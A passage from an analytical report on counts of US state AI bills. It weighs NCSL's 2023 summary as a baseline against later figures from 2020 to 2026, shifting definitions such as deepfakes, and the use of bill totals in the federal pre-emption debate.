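- Mississippi gave $15 million to the University of Mississippi for data science and AI, among other science programmes.
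- Georgia added $5 million to a $65 million federal grant for AI in manufacturing.
- North Carolina gave $5.2 million to two school districts for an AI safety pilot.
- New Mexico gave $290,000 to one charter school for AI equipment.

They total about $25.5 million. Mississippi accounts for more than half of that, and it is unclear how much of its share went to AI.

West Virginia's road pilot is meant to predict repairs so that crews can maintain roads before they fail. Maryland's H 622 made AI eligible for a manufacturing grant programme, which helps private companies adopt it. EPIC describes the programme as aimed at small and medium-sized businesses.

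### Resolutions

California's SCR 17 commits the legislature to the principles in the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, such as protection from algorithmic discrimination and access to a human alternative. Louisiana's SCR 49 requests a report from a legislative committee on AI in state operations and on protecting consumers. Its definition of AI refers to problem-solving "directly to consumers", which is odd wording for a study of government.

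Senator Chris Lee told Stateline that he had asked ChatGPT to write Hawaii's resolution to Congress and had used the result unchanged. He wanted to show both the good and the bad of the technology. The resolution passed with support from both parties.

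## How well does it serve as a baseline for later years?

The 2023 summary is a usable baseline for the number of AI bills if the later figure is a final total from another odd-numbered year. By NCSL's figures, legislatures introduced roughly 7.5 to 10.5 times as many AI measures in 2025 as in 2023. The summary is a poor baseline for the number of states involved, because almost every state in session had introduced AI measures by 2024.

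### NCSL's figures from 2020 to 2026

NCSL has compiled a list for every year since 2019. Route Fifty reports that in 2020 at least 15 states introduced AI measures and only Massachusetts and Utah passed any. NCSL's figures for 2022 were only slightly higher, with at least 17 states introducing measures and four approving them.

Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn's study from Virginia Commonwealth University is the best source for the number of bills. They found 888 measures in the fifty states and DC from 2019 to 2024, of which 142 passed (127 enacted bills and 15 adopted resolutions). Introductions rose from 132 in 2023 to 470 in 2024.

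The study also gives the percentage of each year's measures that came from Democratic, Republican and divided legislatures. The yearly counts that fit those percentages and the six-year total are 75 measures in 2019, 61 in 2020, 84 in 2021 and 66 in 2022. By these counts, introductions did not grow steadily before doubling in 2023. The same method gives 26 approvals in 2023 and 68 in 2024. The 2023 figure is consistent with NCSL's total of 27 if one of NCSL's measures came from Puerto Rico, which the study excludes.

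| Year | Measures introduced | States that introduced any | States that approved any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 61 | At least 15 | 2 |
| 2022 | 66 | At least 17 | 4 |
| 2023 | 132 | At least 25 by July | 18 |
| 2024 | 470 | At least 45 | 31 |
| 2025 | Over 1,000 | 50 | 38 |
| 2026, to 20 March | Over 800 | 44 | 13 |

The table leaves out DC and the territories, though DC, Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands all considered AI bills in 2025. According to NCSL's Chelsea Canada, cited in the Cato Institute's *States remain AI regulatory leader*, that year's total was over 1,000 bills, more than twice the 2024 number. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing*, report that the 38 states enacted roughly 100 laws.

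NCSL does not appear to have published a final total for 2026. The Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) gives March figures from NCSL's tracker, when most sessions were still running. Only 14 measures had passed by then, and 726 bills were pending.

Other trackers cover more of the year. New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 109 AI laws in 29 states by 1 July, its director reports in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, reports more than 1,500 bills in 45 states in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Neither figure should be used to extend NCSL's series. For 2025, the New York University team counted 159 laws, while the usual NCSL figure is about 100.

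### How much growth?

The multiple depends on which 2023 total goes underneath:

- 2024 over 2023, both from the Virginia study: 470 / 132 = 3.6
- 2024 from the study over NCSL's own 2023 minimum: 470 / 115 = 4.1
- 2025 over the study's 2023 total: 1,000 / 132 = 7.6
- 2025 over NCSL's minimum: 1,000 / 115 = 8.7

The better multiple for 2024 is 3.6, because the same researchers counted both years the same way. The study ends in 2024, so extending the comparison to 2025 means mixing two counts. MultiState's separate series has fewer than 200 bills in 2023, over 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025, which also implies that the 2023 total more than tripled by 2024 and grew more than sixfold by 2025.

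The starting year affects the growth figure even more than the choice of total does. The 2024 figure is 7.1 times the 66 introductions of 2022, which is twice the multiple measured from 2023. For showing how legislatures reacted to ChatGPT, 2022 is the better starting year because lawmakers were already responding to it in the 2023 sessions.

Approvals grew 2.6-fold between 2023 and 2024, but introductions grew faster, so the share of measures that passed fell from about 20% to 14%.

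### Odd and even years

The four legislatures that skip even-numbered years, those of Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas, barely affect the number of bills. Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn's ranking lists 23 measures from these states over six years, 16 of them from Texas.

Carryover of unfinished bills probably matters more. Most two-year cycles begin in an odd year, so the 2023 list should consist mainly of new bills, while a 2024 list could also include bills left over from 2023. NCSL's 2026 tracker seems to include carried-over bills. The Free State Foundation gives four approved measures as examples, and the three from New York, South Carolina and Vermont have 2025 in their labels. The label may only mark the start of a two-year session, but IAPP also notes that many bills were held over from 2025 into 2026.

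The Virginia study implies that 106 of the 132 measures from 2023 had not passed by the end of that year. Even if all 106 had carried over into 2024, 364 of that year's 470 would have been new, or 2.8 times the 2023 total. Carryover therefore can't explain the increase, though it may exaggerate it. Adding the years together is riskier, because a bill pending in two years could count twice among the 888.

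Comparing 2023 with 2025 avoids most of this. All fifty legislatures met in both years, and most of them were starting a new cycle.

### Running totals and closing totals

NCSL's mid-year counts are much lower than its full-year counts, but they are often still cited later. News From The States reported more than 300 bills for January to June 2024, compared with the study's 470 for the full year. The number of states with AI bills also rose, from at least 40 in Pluribus News' *Lawmakers explore AI benefits, risks at national summit* that summer to at least 45 in NCSL's later count.

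The gap was wider in 2025. In a press release of 14 May, NCSL (2025) reported about 550 bills in at least 45 states and Puerto Rico. That is 4.8 times the 2023 figure of 115, while the figure of over 1,000 is 8.7 times as high as in 2023.

The usual 2025 approval figures may be mid-year numbers too. NCSL's figure of 38 states is close to Brennen's count of 39 states with new AI laws by 1 July 2025, which rose to 46 by the end of December. In March 2026, an NCSL policy associate told an Arizona committee that roughly 45 states had approved measures in 2025 and that NCSL had tracked over 1,200 bills, according to Citizen Portal's *NCSL policy associate briefs Arizona committee on surge of state AI laws* (2026). That article is a machine-written summary of the hearing and carries a warning about possible errors, so its numbers need checking against the video. If the numbers are right, comparing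 the closing total of 27 approvals for 2023 with "about 100" for 2025 understates the growth in laws.

### What counts as an AI bill has changed

NCSL's treatment of deepfakes shifted after 2023. The Virginia study reports one approved measure for Minnesota in six years. Minnesota's law on policing tools was on the 2023 list, so its election deepfake law of the same year almost certainly was not. But the study's examples of approved measures include deepfake laws that Colorado, Indiana and New Mexico passed in 2024. The slides in NCSL's *State Legislative Update* (2024) show that NCSL was still mapping deepfake bills separately in May of that year, so some laws may have been on both lists.

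By 2026 the overlap could be large. The Free State Foundation's description of that year's legislation includes 188 deepfake bills. If the total of over 800 includes them, they make up almost a quarter of it, and a comparison with 2023 should leave most of them out.

The subject labels also changed. Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn's topics include child pornography, housing, personhood, provenance and taxes, none of which was among NCSL's thirteen categories in January 2024. They define "Responsible Use" more narrowly than the name suggests, as bills that prohibit AI tools that contribute to algorithmic discrimination. About half the measures have one label and a third have two, while Washington's S 5838 has eight, so an increase in one category can partly reflect more labels per measure.

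IAPP compares 589 private-sector bills in 2025 with 86 in 2023, a 6.8-fold increase, but the 2023 figure is doubtful. In the Virginia study, 264 of the 888 measures, or 30%, concerned private-sector use. At that rate, 2023 would have had about 39 such bills, and the increase would be 15-fold. Neither multiple is safe to quote, because the 30% is a six-year average and may not hold for 2023.

NCSL's current bill database begins in 2025, so a researcher can't use it to search for 2023 bills. They would have to classify the 2023 list by hand to compare the years under one set of rules.

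### When every state has a bill

The count of states was informative in 2023, when it showed interest spreading from 17 states to 25 or more, but it no longer shows much. At least 45 states introduced AI measures in 2024, when only 46 legislatures had regular sessions. All 50 did in 2025, so the count cannot rise further. A drop to 45 in 2026 would look like fading interest, even though four legislatures had no regular session that year.

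A count of states also treats a state with one bill the same as a state with a hundred. New York introduced 128 of the study's 888 measures and approved three, while South Dakota introduced one and passed it. New York, California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New Jersey together account for 43% of all introductions.

Counting the states that approve AI measures is still useful, because that number can fall as well as rise. Brennen found 29 states with new AI laws by 1 July 2026, ten fewer than a year earlier, and suggests that federal pressure may have discouraged some legislatures. The comparison is provisional, since ten of the states without a new law were still in session.

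### Research on the lists

Researchers can use NCSL's lists as a ready-made set of bills to classify. Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn used them to compare the parties and found that Republican legislatures introduced 26% of the measures but approved 41% of those that passed. In 2023, Republican legislatures approved more measures than Democratic ones, 14 to 12 by the counts that fit the study's percentages. They did not do so in any of the study's other five years, so 2023 is an unusual baseline for studying party differences.

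Two teams can still get different datasets from the same source. Another group of academics collected the fifty states' 2024 AI laws from NCSL and had 79 to analyse. The Virginia study's percentages imply only 68 approvals that year, even though it also counted resolutions and included DC.

State lawmakers used the figures to encourage each other. The open letter in IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation* (2024) compares the 18 states and Puerto Rico that acted in 2023 with the 31 states, Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands that acted in 2024. Its signatories said they had been working together since 2022 and wanted a balanced, bipartisan approach. Counting states was a sensible way to encourage other lawmakers, because a legislator deciding whether to act may care more about how many states have acted than about how many bills they filed.

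### Evidence of a patchwork

The same growth became an argument for federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. In November 2025 President Trump called for one federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes," according to WLF (2026), a blog of the Washington Legal Foundation. A month later he signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

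Supporters of pre-emption often cite the number of bills. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, mentioned 1,200 bills when he described fifty states "going in fifty different directions," according to the Institute for Family Studies (2026). The Free State Foundation cites NCSL's count of over 800 bills to argue that a company could in theory face 51 different laws on one activity, and that this burden would fall hardest on start-ups. The technology trade association CCIA makes a similar case without citing a total. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, reports the association's concern that companies face different definitions, duties and enforcement standards from state to state.

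A company had far fewer state AI laws to follow in 2023 than the number of bills suggests, because most bills fail. The Institute for Family Studies cites MultiState's finding that 136 of 1,136 AI bills (12%) were enacted. In the Virginia study, 16% of all bills passed, but only 9% of private-sector bills did, or 23 in six years. Not all of those 23 are restrictions, since the study's private-sector examples include grants for businesses that adopt AI.

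This reply has become weaker since then. Private-sector bills were the largest category in 2025, and Brennen lists new laws in 2026 on chatbots, health insurers and pricing. Dozens of laws can be expensive to follow even if hundreds of other bills died. Whether they form a patchwork depends on how far they conflict, and finding that out requires reading them. Most of the 14 chatbot laws that states enacted in the first half of 2026 build on the same two laws from California and New York, which suggests some convergence. But Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, points to online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal data they can collect to do it. One such conflict is better evidence for pre-emption than a total of 1,200 bills.

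### NCSL as a party to the dispute

NCSL has consistently lobbied against federal pre-emption. In a May 2025 press release, it announced a letter urging Congress to reject a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, and cited the figure of 550 bills as proof that states were leading on the subject. In June, NCSL (2025) reported that its officers had written to every senator to oppose both the moratorium and a plan to tie federal broadband money to compliance with it. The Senate rejected the moratorium.

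A committee prepared the draft directive in NCSL's *Policy Directives and Resolutions* (2026) for the organisation's July summit. It opposes "any attempt" by Congress, federal agencies or the administration to pre-empt state AI law, but accepts federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, took a similar position at the panel that Keith covered on 1 December. He wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts.

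Congress was still considering pre-emption then. In June a coalition of state lawmakers had opposed a three-year pre-emption in the draft Great American AI Act, according to StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*. At the December panel, Utah Representative Doug Fiefia objected to a three-year provision in another proposal, the Frontier AI Act. The executive order had produced little direct action by mid-June. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found no sign at that time that the White House had sued a state over an AI law or withheld money.

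NCSL's lobbying is a reason to check its later totals, although supporters of pre-emption also benefit from high numbers, and MultiState's independent count for 2025 is about as large. The lobbying is a weaker reason to doubt the 2023 summary, because NCSL last updated that page in January 2024, sixteen months before its letter against the moratorium.
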